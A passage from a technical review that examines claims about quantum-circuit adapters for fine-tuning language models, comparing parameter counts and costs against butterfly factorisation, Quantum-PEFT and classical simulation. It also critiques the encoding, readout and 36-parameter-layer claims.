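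The SmolLM2 results give some reason to doubt this argument, which works only if larger blocks help by mixing more entries rather than by having more parameters. In the earlier comparison at similar parameter counts, the rotations mixed twice as many entries as the unconstrained blocks but did no better. A larger difference in block size might still matter.

A direct test would put a 2,000-parameter circuit in front of each of SmolLM2's 210 projections, for a total of about 420,000 parameters. The existing adapters with 8 × 8 blocks use 442,000 parameters and give a perplexity of 34.38, so the circuits would need a lower perplexity than that to save parameters. To support the whole argument, they would need a perplexity close to 29.94. The researchers could run this test on a classical computer.

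### Running the same circuit on a classical computer

A classical computer can also store the 2,000 angles, which take up 16 kilobytes as 64-bit numbers. It applies the circuit gate by gate. Rotating one of the ten qubits changes the 1,024 amplitudes in 512 pairs, which takes 2,048 multiplications. All 2,000 rotations take about 4.1 million multiplications, and the fixed CZ gates between them only change signs. Multiplying by the full matrix would take 1.05 million, so the compressed form needs about four times as much arithmetic but much less memory.

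A Llama activation has 4,096 entries, so it needs 12 qubits. A 200-layer circuit would have 2,400 angles and take about 20 million multiplications per token, or 0.25% of the model's arithmetic.

Amplitude encoding keeps this simulation easy at any realistic size. An activation with $d$ entries needs only $\log_2 d$ qubits, and the classical computer stores all $d$ numbers before it loads them. Reaching 50 qubits this way would require an activation with about $10^{15}$ entries.

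*Quantum-PEFT* (Koike-Akino, Tonin and colleagues, 2025) already uses circuits of this kind to fine-tune models on graphics cards. The circuits alternate single-qubit rotations with CZ gates, and the number of angles grows only with the logarithm of the matrix size. The shortest version describes a 4,096 × 4,096 rotation with 34 angles. The method combines a few columns from each of two such matrices into an update to the frozen weights.

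On DeBERTaV3, a language model for tasks such as classifying sentences, this method averaged 86.42 on five tasks with 13,000 trained parameters. LoRA scored 86.12 with 330,000, and a refined version of LoRA scored 87.05 with 320,000. Circuit structure can evidently save parameters in some cases, but the saving does not depend on quantum hardware.

### Butterfly factorisation

Orthogonal finetuning has its own method for building large rotations from few parameters. *Parameter-Efficient Orthogonal Finetuning via Butterfly Factorization* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) takes the method from the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm for splitting a signal into frequencies.

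Take four entries. The first step rotates entries 1 and 2 together, and 3 and 4 together. The second step rotates entry 1 with 3, and 2 with 4. Every output now depends on all four inputs, although each rotation involved only two numbers. Each further step doubles the number of entries that can influence an output, so 4,096 entries take 12 steps. Each step has 2,048 rotations with one angle each, which gives

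$$12 \times 2{,}048 = 24{,}576$$

parameters, compared with almost 8.4 million for a general rotation.

Rotating one qubit in a 12-qubit quantum circuit also rotates 2,048 pairs of amplitudes, but all by the same angle. A layer of 12 single-qubit rotations is therefore a butterfly with 12 different angles instead of 24,576.

| Rotation of 4,096 entries | Trained parameters | Multiplications per token |
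|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 blocks, as in the Llama adapter | 6,144 | 16,384 |
| Butterfly with 12 steps | 24,576 | 98,304 |
| 12-qubit circuit with 200 layers, simulated | 2,400 | about 20 million |
| General rotation | 8,386,560 | about 16.8 million |

The butterfly needs about ten times as many parameters as the circuit but about 1/200 as much arithmetic. Engineers can multiply it into the frozen weights after training, as they can with other pure rotations.

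Butterflies, like short quantum circuits, can produce only some of the possible rotations. When Liu and colleagues tested approximations of random 512 × 512 rotations, a butterfly with 2,304 parameters came closer than separate 16 × 16 blocks with 3,840 parameters in total.

They also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and measured its score on MMLU with five worked examples in each prompt. The butterfly version scored 47.9%, separate 16 × 16 blocks 47.5% and LoRA 47.3%. The two rotation methods each used about half as many parameters as LoRA. This butterfly had only two steps, so it still mixed entries in groups of 16. On the image generator Stable Diffusion, a butterfly that mixed all the entries made generated faces follow a given outline more accurately. Its error was 5.667, compared with 6.407 for separate blocks with about the same number of parameters.

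### Loading and reading 4,096 entries

For every token, a quantum processor would also have to load the whole activation into one 12-qubit state and then read all of it out.

Loading is expensive because the circuit has to specify 4,096 arbitrary numbers. Sun, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotically Optimal Circuit Depth for Quantum State Preparation and General Unitary Synthesis*, prove that without extra qubits, the required depth grows as $2^n/n$ for $n$ qubits, which is almost in proportion to the length of the vector. They quote a formula by Plesch and Brukner for the number of CNOT gates when $n$ is even:

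$$\tfrac{23}{24}\,2^n - 2^{n/2+1} + \tfrac{5}{3}$$

For 12 qubits, this gives 3,799 two-qubit gates to load the activation, over three times the 1,100 in the trained part, a 200-layer brickwork circuit. At ibm_basquecountry's CZ error rate, the chance of loading the activation without a CZ error would be about 0.1%.

Extra qubits can shorten the circuit. *Quantum State Preparation with Optimal Circuit Depth* (2022) reduces the depth to the order of $n$, but the number of extra qubits grows exponentially with $n$, so a Llama activation would need thousands. Vectors that are mostly zeros take fewer resources to load, but Llama's activations are not mostly zeros.

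Multiverse's researchers have since moved away from amplitude encoding for this reason. In their Qwen3 study, Amoussou and colleagues write that loading a general vector of this kind takes circuits "far beyond what NISQ hardware can execute coherently". NISQ refers to today's noisy quantum processors.

Reading the result is a separate problem. The squares of 4,096 amplitudes add up to 1, so a typical amplitude is $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$. With 8,192 shots, each reading would occur only twice on average. The error of an amplitude after $N$ shots is about $1/(2\sqrt{N})$, so an error of 1% requires

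$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{N}} = \frac{0.01}{64}, \qquad N = 10{,}240{,}000.$$

At 250 microseconds between shots, that is about 43 minutes per token, or less if several copies of the circuit run side by side.

Ten million shots give this accuracy for one typical amplitude. *A Quantum Speed-Up for Approximating the Top Eigenvectors of a Matrix* (2024) gives a number of shots that guarantees it for all $d$ amplitudes at once, with a failure probability of at most $\delta$:

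$$N = \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01/64$ and $\delta = 5\%$, this is about 490 million. Even then, the measurements give only the sizes of the amplitudes, not their signs.

Many quantum algorithms need only a few averages from the final state, so they avoid a full readout. *An Introduction to Quantum Computing for Statisticians and Data Scientists* (2021) warns that reading out a full vector can take more operations than the quantum computation itself. The adapter requires a full readout because the frozen value projection needs all 4,096 numbers.

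### The adapter as a 12-qubit operator

Aizpurua and colleagues also argue that their adapter has a richer structure than an ordinary quantum circuit of the same depth. To show this, they treat all 1,024 blocks as one operation on 12 qubits. Ten qubits hold the number of the block, and two hold the position within it:

$$U = \sum_{b=1}^{1024} |b\rangle\langle b| \otimes Q_b$$

If the first ten qubits hold the number $b$, the operation applies block $Q_b$ to the other two.

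The researchers then write $U$ as a sum of as few terms as possible, each acting separately on the ten qubits and the two qubits. The number of terms is the operator Schmidt rank. A rank of 1 means the operation does not entangle the two groups. The maximum rank for this split is 16, because every 4 × 4 matrix is a combination of 16 basic ones.

The trained adapter has a rank of 16. A one-layer brickwork circuit has a rank of 1, and random brickwork circuits needed at least four layers to reach 16. The researchers conclude that the adapter belongs to a "strictly different ansatz class", meaning a different family of circuits.

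The rank is a poor measure of what the adapter learned, because it reaches 16 whenever the blocks are varied enough. It reached 16 for 1,024 random rotations, and for the trained adapter after the researchers multiplied its parameters by 10. The strengths of the terms are more informative. Their squares add up to 1, and the identity component alone accounts for 0.953² = 91% of the total.

The depth comparison is also uneven. The hardware runs used no qubits for the ten-qubit block number, because each group of four had its own two-qubit circuit. An actual 12-qubit version would have to apply a different block for each block number. By the $4R + n$ parameter count, it would generally need at least 1,533 real two-qubit gates to represent the adapter's 6,144 parameters, or about 280 layers in a brickwork circuit.

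### Approximation, better gates and error correction

After approximate compilation for three and four qubits, Aizpurua and colleagues plan to move to five and six qubits as gates improve. They expect fault-tolerant quantum computers to eventually "unlock the full theoretical advantage".

The researchers base their case for approximation on the full-size rotations in SmolLM2. On average, these rotations have only 4.7% to 7.8% of the researchers' reference value for the entanglement of a random rotation, and operations with little entanglement often have short circuits. But the rotations also have many small components. Across the three sizes of rotation, the average number of components at least 1% as strong as the largest ranged from 84 to 201.

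Those small components may be the ones that matter. In the Llama adapter, the identity component has a strength of 0.953, so a compiler that replaced the whole adapter with the identity would get a close match by this measure but lose the entire improvement in perplexity. The researchers would need to judge approximate circuits by the model's perplexity, but they report no such test.

Approximate compilation also saves nothing during training, because a classical computer has to train and store the large rotation before it can search for a shorter circuit.

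Better gates would reduce the errors described earlier, and a fault-tolerant computer would correct most of those that remain by spreading each qubit's information over many physical qubits. But the activation would still have to be loaded, and the counts would still vary randomly. The 12-qubit circuit would also remain easy to simulate.

Circuits that are hard to simulate need more qubits and therefore a different encoding. Amoussou and colleagues load activations as rotation angles, so the number of qubits grows with the number of entries. Large trained circuits often have barren plateaus, where gradients shrink exponentially with the number of qubits and training stalls. *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues, 2023) finds that many circuits designed to avoid this problem are also easy to simulate, sometimes after a quantum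 computer has collected some initial data. The evidence comes from individual cases and does not rule out a useful exception. Amoussou and colleagues write that it "remains unclear" whether a useful range of larger circuits exists.

### The layer with 36 parameters

Aizpurua and colleagues at Multiverse make a bigger claim about saving parameters in their paper on tensor network disentanglers, first published in 2024 and revised in 2026. They report reducing a layer of the compressed SmolLM2 from 110,592 classical parameters to about 36, with only a 0.26% rise in perplexity.

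The method starts with a weight matrix $W$ from the attention part of the tenth layer, which takes in 576 numbers and produces 192. The researchers rewrite it as a chain of small arrays, known as a tensor network, and then look for two quantum circuits that simplify the chain:

$$W \approx U\,M\,V^\top$$

Here $U$ and $V^\top$ are the circuits, and $M$ is what remains of the chain. The circuits are called disentanglers because they remove correlations between the arrays. The researchers adjust one gate at a time to bring $M$ closer to a form in which the arrays are independent and $M$ has 36 parameters. Simplifying the original chain this far without the circuits raised perplexity by 9.7%.

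The 36 parameters do not include those of the circuits. For this result, the researchers used one ten-qubit gate and one eight-qubit gate. As general real rotations, these have up to

$$523{,}776 + 32{,}640 = 556{,}416$$

parameters, about five times as many as the original matrix. The paper acknowledges that the circuits have "at least as many trainable parameters as W", but does not count them as classical because a quantum processor would apply them.

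That distinction does not save memory. Classical control electronics send the pulses for a circuit's gates to the quantum processor on every run, because the processor does not store the gates permanently. A classical computer therefore has to keep the angles that define those pulses.

The ten-qubit gate is also far too large for current hardware. By the earlier count, a general one would take about 131,000 two-qubit gates. The researchers tried using layers of two-qubit gates instead of the large gates, which comes close to testing whether a circuit with few parameters can replace a large rotation. After 35 layers, the remaining chain was almost as entangled as at the start, with an average entropy near 2.9, whereas one layer of the largest gates had reduced it to 0.07. However, the researchers did not run the optimisation to its limit, and entropy does not directly measure how well the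 model predicts text.

The version that ran partly on an IBM processor used two-qubit gates. Multiverse Computing's software cannot yet run larger gates on hardware, so the company has tested the 36-parameter layer only in simulation.
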